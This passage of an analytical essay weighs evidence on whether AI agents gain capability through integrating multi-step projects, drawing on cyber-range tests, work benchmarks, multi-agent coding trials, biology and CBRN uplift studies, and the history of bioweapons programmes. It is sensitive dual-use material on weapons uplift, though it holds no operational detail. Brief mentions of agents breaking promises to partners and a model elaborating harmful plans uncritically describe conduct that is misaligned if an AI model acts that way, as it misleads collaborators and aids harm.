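Here the newer model finishes 2.7 times as many projects, with better steps contributing a factor of 1.7 and better integration a factor of 1.6. Clustered failures would make the ratio too high for both models, but if the clustering is similar, much of that error cancels out when the two are compared. Both tests need the same budget per step, or a model with more time to retry on whole projects would seem better at integration.

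The test would take many attempts, because a model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. AISI's puzzle scores also can't simply be multiplied to predict success on the ranges, because the puzzles are not the steps that make up the ranges.

The next best evidence comes from models that score equally on single steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with models that developers keep on their own servers. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled, and on average got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. Another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet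 4.5 on the range.

In both cases, a model's results on single tasks overstated its ability to do whole projects, as we would expect if integration were a separate ability. AISI is more cautious because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. AISI could test this by starting GLM-5.2 just after the point where it stalled. If the model then continued easily, the likely explanation would be one hard step.

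The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare two generations of models, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real systems | 15% | 38% |

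The multi-stage scenarios test planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. Success on them more than doubled, from 27 to 59 percent, while single-task scores rose by 15 points or less. But if a scenario had ten equally hard steps, that increase would only require success on each step to rise from about 88 to 95 percent. Scores on two of the three kinds of single task rose by a similar amount. Those two scores also reached 100 percent, so they may understate the gain in skill. On the harder challenges with real software and devices, success rose by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than on the scenarios. Some of these challenges may also involve several steps, but the gain is a reason to doubt that skill had stopped improving.

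Changing the software around a model, called the harness, comes closer to varying integration alone. The harness runs the model's tools, stores its notes and retries actions that fail. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

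AISI found that in late 2024, the best harnesses raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 percent over the best models with a minimal harness, but the gap has since narrowed. Newer models may do more of the integration themselves, but AISI also suggests that the benchmark may have become too easy or that harnesses may have lagged behind the models. A harness can also improve single steps, for instance by giving the model a better search tool. Chen and colleagues leave open how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness.

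### A network with no planned route

The multiplication test requires a list of steps, which the most realistic range so far doesn't have. That range, AISI's Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Its builders followed many recommended security practices and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. AISI gave the models a goal and left them to work out how to reach it.

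*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

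The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Combining findings and repairing tools are clearly integration, but the work also took expert knowledge of several technical fields, so the result could come from better integration, greater expertise or both.

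AISI could distinguish a gap in integration from a gap in skill by reconstructing the steps of a successful run and giving each one to GPT-5.6 Sol from a correct starting point. If the older model can do every step but never reaches the goal by itself, it probably lacks the ability to integrate the steps. If it fails at one or two steps, a gap in skill could account for the whole difference.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one standard set of protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI adds that larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, but it didn't measure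 how much the models would help a human attacker.

The most important caveats for the coordination hypothesis are that the network was small and the goal was narrow. The range had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that real organisations accumulate, so the models had less to keep track of than they would in most real networks. Zero Energy shows that they can complete a difficult project without help, but a larger project might need much more integration while requiring the same level of technical skill.

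### Paid projects and research tasks

Whole-project scores have also risen steeply in ordinary work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

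The index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, which a single-step score couldn't do once models get most steps right. But if a typical project had 20 equally hard steps, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 83 to 96 percent, and better skill alone could explain that. The index measures what clients care about, but without scores for the parts of each project, it can't show how much of the gain came from fitting the parts together.

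For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task, although GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. We would expect high partial scores and no complete successes if a task has many requirements and missing one is enough to fail.

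The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so the 17-point gap reflects something that the combined benchmarks don't measure well. It could be integration, judgement or writing. Epoch reports that on the research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that doesn't recognise a weak result has no reason to redo it, so this is partly a failure of integration. Choosing which findings matter is closer to a skill, and may rest on tacit knowledge.

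These results fit the workplace evidence that people still have to check and combine what AI produces. They also make it unlikely that agents have solved integration in general. The security ranges give a model a clear goal and a definite sign of success, while Epoch's tasks require it to judge whether the work is good enough. An agent can recover from a failed login much more easily than from an unconvincing argument, because a failed login produces an immediate error.

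### Agents that work with other agents

If a project is too large for one agent, several agents have to divide the work. CooperBench tests how well they do this on 652 programming tasks from 12 software projects. It compares a single agent building two features with two agents, running the same model, that build one feature each and can message each other. The total work and the model's skill are the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates how much dividing the work hurts performance much better than most of the evidence on people does.

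With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents that split two features between them succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent building both. The pairs spent up to 20 percent of their budget on messages, which reduced direct conflicts between their edits by about 30 percent but didn't clearly raise the success rate. Agents could avoid changing the same lines of code and still build features that didn't work together.

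The researchers sorted more than 200 failures into three groups. In 42 percent, an agent didn't properly account for what its partner had done. For example, one agent might announce a new function, and the other might use it incorrectly because it hadn't looked at the code. Another 32 percent involved broken promises or claims that the partner couldn't check, and 26 percent involved unanswered questions. Human teams have the same problems, as when the pharmacist's new dose limit never reached the programmer.

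CooperBench is evidence against the idea that agents reduce coordination costs because they can exchange information almost instantly. Its agents exchanged 10 to 30 messages per task and still misunderstood each other. For these models, letting one agent keep the whole task took less coordination because it avoided hand-offs.

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones can finish much longer tasks alone. They may also be better partners, especially if the software around them makes them check each other's work before relying on it. But CooperBench argues that working with a partner is a separate ability, which doesn't automatically come with better programming. If so, a single agent's progress on long tasks is a poor guide to what a team of agents can do on a project too large for any one of them.

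## What human uplift trials have measured

Human uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who have only conventional tools, so they measure the person and the model together. Tests of models alone miss the effect of the user's expertise. A novice may not know what to ask a capable model, while an expert may get good work out of a weaker one by correcting its mistakes.

Some trials score answers to questions or a written plan, and a few score practical laboratory work, either task by task or as a finished workflow. Trials of separate, well-prepared tasks can't test the coordination hypothesis, however many people take part, because the researchers have already done the integration work.

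### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 76 had only the internet.

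Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

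Four people with LLMs (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. No single task showed a significant difference either. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8 percent of the LLM group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeding. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the one for all participants, because having an LLM could have affected who kept coming.

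Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step. A statistical model that treats each task as a sequence of steps gives a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

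The trial could easily have missed a modest effect on the whole workflow because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. They calculate that, at the rate they found, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

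### Separate tasks, done alone

To complete the "workflow", participants had to succeed at three tasks, but they did not have to use the product of one task in the next. Hong and colleagues write that participants "did not integrate them into an end-to-end workflow". The researchers supplied the main materials for the last core task, so a flawed product from the previous task couldn't spoil it. They had also equipped the laboratory and bought the supplies. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but otherwise they could work on several tasks in parallel.

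The trial didn't test teamwork either. Participants worked independently, and the researchers blocked e-mail and messaging to prevent outside help. There were therefore no hand-offs between people for an LLM to eliminate.

Participants still had to do some integration within each task, which could involve many steps over several days, and they had to divide their time between tasks. If LLMs had helped greatly with this kind of planning, the LLM group should have finished more tasks or finished them sooner. That group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, but Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in timing for any other task or for the three core tasks together.

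The AI was also very different from a modern agent. Participants had chat models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. These models could answer questions and interpret photographs, but they couldn't watch the bench, keep track of samples or detect a failure that the participant didn't mention. The novice had to manage the project and consult the model when needed. The trial therefore measured how well people could integrate the model's answers into their own work, which is close to the opposite of having an agent integrate the work for them.

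### Bad advice at the computer

Most participants failed at assembling DNA, one of the core tasks. They first had to use a computer to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable method of joining them, and then do the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. This made it seem that the novices knew what to do but could not carry out the lab work.

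Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used a wrong combination in the laboratory.

| LLM group, DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
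| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had any chance of succeeding at the hands-on work, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. The original count of 56 implied a success rate of 21 percent. The true rate for the whole group could be lower than 41 percent, because people who chose well at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench.

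By these figures, the computer step was about as large a barrier as the hands-on work. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 percent got past the computer step, and 41 percent of those succeeded at the hands-on work. If better advice had given all 60 a workable approach and 41 percent had still succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, without any improvement in manual skill or coordination.

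This is evidence that the models lacked skill. Participants had the information they needed to choose the right pieces, and choosing correctly required neither hands-on skill nor a colleague's help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues saw models generate wrong sequences and recommend the wrong materials. The result counts against the view that the models already knew enough and novices lacked only hands-on skill, and against explaining the failures entirely by poor integration.

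Integration may still have played a part. Novices often wrote poor prompts, and the mid-2025 models responded badly to them, so some of the bad advice may have occurred because the model never received information in a usable form. Some participants may also have lost track of which pieces they had meant to use. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poor prompts better. Repeating the trial with newer models could therefore show more uplift from better answers, from easier communication between novice and model, or from both.

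The reanalysis covers only one of the trial's tasks and only the LLM group, so it doesn't show whether people with the internet alone chose any better. Fixing this task also might not have raised the completion rate for the whole workflow by much, because many people would still have had to get through the next task.

### Is tacit knowledge the barrier?

Some people took the trial's headline result as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, since a chatbot can't teach the feel of laboratory work. Other evidence from the trial fits that view. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey laboratory technique better than text does. From week two to week eight, people with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs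 would have helped. Those who used LLMs most were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the barrier is much lower than commonly believed, and that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. By their estimates, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' lack of basic skills as a safeguard.

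The Active Site trial supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it traditionally depends on a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet learned to do it. Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, but this is weaker evidence because those students had teachers and years of practice. In the trial, 17 of the 29 people who had a workable approach to assembling DNA still failed, so hands-on work was still a substantial barrier.

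Part of this dispute is about integration, which matters more than dexterity for carrying out a protocol in order, on time and without missing a step. Jia and colleagues also describe a "communal" kind of tacit knowledge, held in the coordinated expertise of a group. An agent that tracks steps and deadlines might provide some of what people call tacit knowledge, even if it can't teach anyone to handle a pipette. But recognising unhealthy cells, or knowing what to try when a standard fix fails, is skill in the ordinary sense. Success rates alone can't show whether a novice lacked integration or skill.

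### A small trial with a real sequence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that came closer to testing a complete workflow. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine three-day procedure with bacteria, in which each phase depended on the one before. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

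| People who completed the procedure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| On the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the difference on the first attempt arose on the second day, when three of five people with AI succeeded but only one of the four remaining people without it did. Everyone who reached the third day finished. AI could have helped people integrate the steps, since the second day involved waiting for the right moment to act on the first day's product, but the results are equally consistent with AI giving better guidance on a single hard phase.

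With five people in each group, a result of three successes to one, or a larger gap in favour of AI, would occur about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. If one person succeeded without AI, all five people with AI would have had to succeed for a standard test to find a significant difference. Human experts also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck. Recovering from errors is a large part of integration, so this help may have hidden some of what AI could contribute, or made the AI look better than it was by itself.

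*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also shows that a model's general knowledge can fail to fit a particular lab. During preparations, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model avoided this problem, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. The effort of getting each instruction from the model to the person is a coordination cost.

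### Larger gains on questions

Trials that score answers have found much larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With LLMs, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts without them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

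The two studies used many of the same models, so more advanced models can't explain why this gain was so much larger than the estimated 1.4-fold gain in the Active Site laboratory. The hands-on skill that laboratory work requires is probably not the full explanation either, because the reanalysis found that many people went wrong at the computer, where manual skill made no difference. Novices may also find it easier to use AI on set questions, because someone has already worked out what to ask and what information matters. For the longest problem, the researchers gave participants the scientific paper it came from. In the laboratory, a novice had to realise that a choice mattered before asking a model about it.

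If this is right, part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 comes from integration that the question-writers had done for the participants. The comparison can't establish that, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and scoring.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On those tasks, the novice made the result worse by asking the wrong question or overruling a correct answer. An agent that did the whole task could avoid these errors, which arose in the hand-off between novice and model. This is some of the best evidence from human trials that reducing hand-offs could matter, though it concerns problems that someone had already defined.

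### Plans on paper

Asking participants to write a plan is a compromise between asking them questions and having them work in a laboratory. A plan has to cover a whole project, and experts can check whether its parts fit together without anyone carrying it out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published procedure involving a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group with only the internet.

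| Who wrote the protocols | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, without a person | 5 | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best still had two critical failures. But better skill alone could make complete protocols much more common, as with the chains of steps in earlier examples, because the average number of failures would only have to fall moderately. Suppose all 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. At an average of 4.3 failures, about 0.7 percent of protocols would have none. At an average of 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, about 15 percent would have none.

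The agents did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, so the biologists added little to the average protocol. The agents evidently didn't need a person to keep a long plan coherent. We can't tell how well the agents would have managed the project once experiments started to fail. Anthropic also warns that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

Two smaller trials gave people more freedom. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write a plan for a biological catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The graders also noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Later, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, with three who had only the internet. The chemists with the model gained significantly more, and said it had substituted for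 expertise they lacked. Everyone worked independently, so the result concerns skill more than coordination.

Amazon ran a much larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Participants with some scientific education planned a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or smuggling operation. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan with the internet, then revised it with the model the next day. The trial didn't test teamwork. Gupta and colleagues refer to 527 "red teams", but they also describe them as 527 participants, and most scenarios involved a lone attacker.

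Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI rated each part and the plan as a whole. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if there was a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model, and it no longer exceeded the limits in a follow-up test. Experts had rated the original model's instruction as expert-level in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the type of weapon, but good instruction often did not lead to a much better plan.

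This could be because participants failed to combine good advice into a coherent plan, as the coordination hypothesis would suggest. They may also have ignored the advice, or already found enough on the internet. Scores for both the parts of a plan and the whole could help distinguish these explanations, since better integration should improve the whole by more than improvements in the parts would explain. But Gupta and colleagues looked for a material gain on any measure and didn't compare the two kinds of score. Also, an expert's rating of a whole plan may mostly reflect how good its parts look.

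### Teams with a model

Very few trials have involved teams. Gupta and colleagues mention an early one at RAND, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Because the trial compared teams with and without LLMs, it could in principle have detected easier coordination. But 15 teams is a small sample, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

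Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 came closer to a modern test of teamwork. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled LLM user, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had the model, so Anthropic could not measure whether it improved their teamwork. Reports of uplift on each part are also a poor guide to how well the parts fit together.

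In a harmless exercise, six biologists each worked with an LLM expert to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams produced better strategies than all three specialists' teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. If the teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result only suggests that the model supplied expertise.

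The graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce the strategies that the pairs produced in 16 hours. A saving this large could include coordination time, because a team without AI might have had to consult several specialists. But the graders didn't estimate coordination time separately, and they had no actual team without AI for comparison.

Reviewers' complaints about the model give more direct evidence on integration. Mythos 5 tended to forget constraints over long sessions, overlook how errors would compound across a project, and carry out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic expects better software around the model could fix some of the forgetting. The reviewers praised how well the model combined knowledge from different fields. It seems to have been better at combining information in a plan than at dealing with parts of the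 plan that go wrong.

Results for newer models are similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November card on two further exercises. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, and in the other, 14 of 16 did. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and this time a team of specialists wrote the best one. Teams also had trouble with the tools around the model. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a dangerous jump in ability.

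These exercises focus on expertise partly because Anthropic's safety thresholds do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's higher biological threshold as the ability to replace rare expert talent. Comparing specialists with generalists is a sensible way to test that. To test coordination, Anthropic would have to compare teams with the same expertise but different help in working together.

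### Which trials could have detected better integration?

Laboratory evidence has lagged behind the models. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still relied on the Active Site trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory, and called that evidence mixed. OpenAI has since used a simulated laboratory to test GPT-6.2 Astra on work that would take several weeks. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This tests integration much more directly than a chat trial does, but it doesn't measure uplift because there were no human participants.

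| Trial | What it scored | Could it have detected better integration? |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 153 novices | Separate laboratory tasks and success at all three core tasks | Within tasks, if the gain was large; not between tasks or people |
| Los Alamos, 10 novices | A finished three-day procedure | Yes, but only an enormous gain |
| Computer-based study, 57 novices | Answers and computer tasks | Only within a task that someone had already defined |
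| Anthropic's protocol trial | A written plan for a whole procedure | In planning, but not in carrying out the plan |
| Amazon, 527 participants | Parts of a written plan and the whole | In planning, but not between people |
| RAND, 15 teams | A team's written plan | In planning and teamwork, if the gain was large |
| Anthropic's team exercises | A team's written plan or strategy | No, because every team had the model |

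Of these trials, only the Los Alamos pilot had people carry out a connected sequence of real-world work, and it was far too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The trials with hundreds of participants or with modern models either separated the tasks or stopped at a written plan. No trial gave novices an agent that could follow a physical project from start to finish. The lack of a clear gain in finished workflows is therefore weak evidence against the coordination hypothesis.

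The trials don't support the hypothesis either. Where they show why people succeeded or failed, the reason is often skill, as with the wrong advice on assembling DNA and the chemists who said the model had filled gaps in their expertise. But researchers designed most of the trials to look for missing knowledge, so they were more likely to find that than a failure of coordination. Even a large end-to-end trial would leave the cause of any gain unclear unless it also measured how well people did each step from a correct starting point.

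## Organisation as a barrier in weapons programmes and secret groups

Participants in uplift trials usually work alone, for eight weeks at most. Weapons programmes have employed thousands of people for decades, so their history covers harmful projects that needed a great deal of coordination. If difficulty coordinating was what held these programmes back, agents that make it easier could weaken an important safeguard, but easier coordination would have changed little if the programmes mainly lacked skill, materials or motivation.

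The best-known argument that organisation was the obstacle is in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012). She argues that the success of a biological weapons programme depends on "intangible factors", such as how it organises and manages its work, and that secrecy makes these harder to get right. In 2014 she expanded the article into a book of the same name, using interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

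Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that using the materials, equipment and scientific papers needed for a biological weapon is much harder than getting them, though officials who assess the threat usually ask whether a country or group can get them. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so scientists have to learn by trial and error, and they write down only part of what they learn. A complete weapon also takes several kinds of specialist, none of whom understands the whole. To combine what they know, they need to work close together, move between teams and trust each other enough to admit mistakes.

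Managers can create or destroy these conditions. They also have to keep the work going, because teams lose knowledge when people leave or stop practising. In the early 2000s, for example, the US government had trouble making a nuclear warhead material it had made before, partly because specialists had retired. Secrecy adds to these problems because a programme that hides from inspectors has to restrict who talks to whom.

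### Five programmes compared

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares four state programmes with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The costs are rough estimates.

| Programme | Duration and cost | Organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Scattered sites, political interference, secrecy | Several working weapons, but not the new generation it wanted |
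| United States | 27 years, $700 million | No unified management, repeated reorganisations, low priority | A small arsenal that didn't meet military needs |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Party loyalists in place of experts, violent interference | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Little outside control, a director who diverted resources | Poisons for assassinations |
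| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Secrecy, goals set by the leader's whims | Failure at every stage |

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains reviews of the book and her reply. She points out that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. It then expanded enormously for two decades without producing the new weapons it was meant to develop. She blames constant political intrusion, a management style that led staff to fake results, and a lack of links between sites, which kept good methods from spreading.

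The American programme had more scientific freedom but no one to coordinate it. About a dozen agencies took part in decisions, often with different aims. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves made sure politicians and the military kept supporting the scientists.

Freedom from interference wasn't enough either. South Africa's government left its scientists alone, and the programme's director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom for personal gain. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts more weight on political leaders, whose orders and policies can shape everything from the choice of weapon to how a programme does its research.

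### Was organisation the binding constraint?

One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asks how the Soviet Union achieved anything if its programme was as badly organised as the book claims. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists at scattered sites could avoid some interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape their government's interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that some facility directors and politicians made progress despite the system. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thinks the Soviet programme had so many problems that it is a poor test of what new technology could do for a better-run one.

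Hymans also objects that the book doesn't clearly define success. In her reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as successful only if it produced weapons that can cause mass casualties. South Africa failed by that standard, but Hymans notes that it produced the assassination weapons its leaders had asked for. He adds that a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown the other way. A programme can therefore be too badly organised to meet its goals and still be very dangerous.

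There were only five programmes and they differed in many ways at once, so the effect of organisation is hard to isolate. The two that got furthest, the Soviet and the American, also had the most money and the most experienced scientists, as we would expect if skill and resources mattered most. Comparing these two gives the best evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. The Soviet programme cost about 50 times as much as the American one, and even if the estimates are far off, its results were disappointing for the money. This suggests that bad organisation wasted much of what the Soviet programme had, but it doesn't show that a programme with few experts and little money would have succeeded if it had been well organised.

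"Organisation" also covers much more than coordination cost. An agent that makes communication easier helps people who want to communicate but lack the time. The Soviet authorities deliberately kept their sites apart so that no one would know too much, and faster messages wouldn't have changed that decision. If frightened scientists invent their results, an agent that passes those results to the next team spreads false information faster. Many of the failures in the book came from fear, secrecy and bad incentives, which easier hand-offs would do little to fix.

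### A cult with money and trained people

Aum Shinrikyo is a better guide to what a private group could do. The fullest account of its weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, and the researchers interviewed or corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises and assesses the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

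By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and went on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a doctor.

Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes. Other members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. This limited how many people could betray the plan, but it also meant few of those doing the work could judge whether it was succeeding. The leader, Shoko Asahara, began and revived projects largely on impulse, and the cult tended to lose interest in them quickly.

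Secrecy delayed the cult's work and limited its access to suppliers. It avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police could trace its purchases. In 1990, the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police didn't know the cult was building weapons facilities, but its leaders expected a raid and had the facilities dismantled. The cult didn't revive its biological programme until 1992. Egert, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, adds that the group lost tacit knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

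The biological attacks apparently harmed no one. According to Bleek, the cult carried them out without evidence that it had produced anything harmful. This was partly a failure of integration, since someone should have noticed that an early step hadn't worked and stopped the later ones. An AI agent tracking the project might have raised the problem, but that would have helped only if Asahara had listened.

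But Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never obtained harmful strains, and he considers obtaining them the greatest hurdle for such groups. He calls the failure "over determined" because several other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even with harmful strains. Better coordination alone would therefore not have been enough. Bleek also warns that the cult's bungling contributed about as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might get further.

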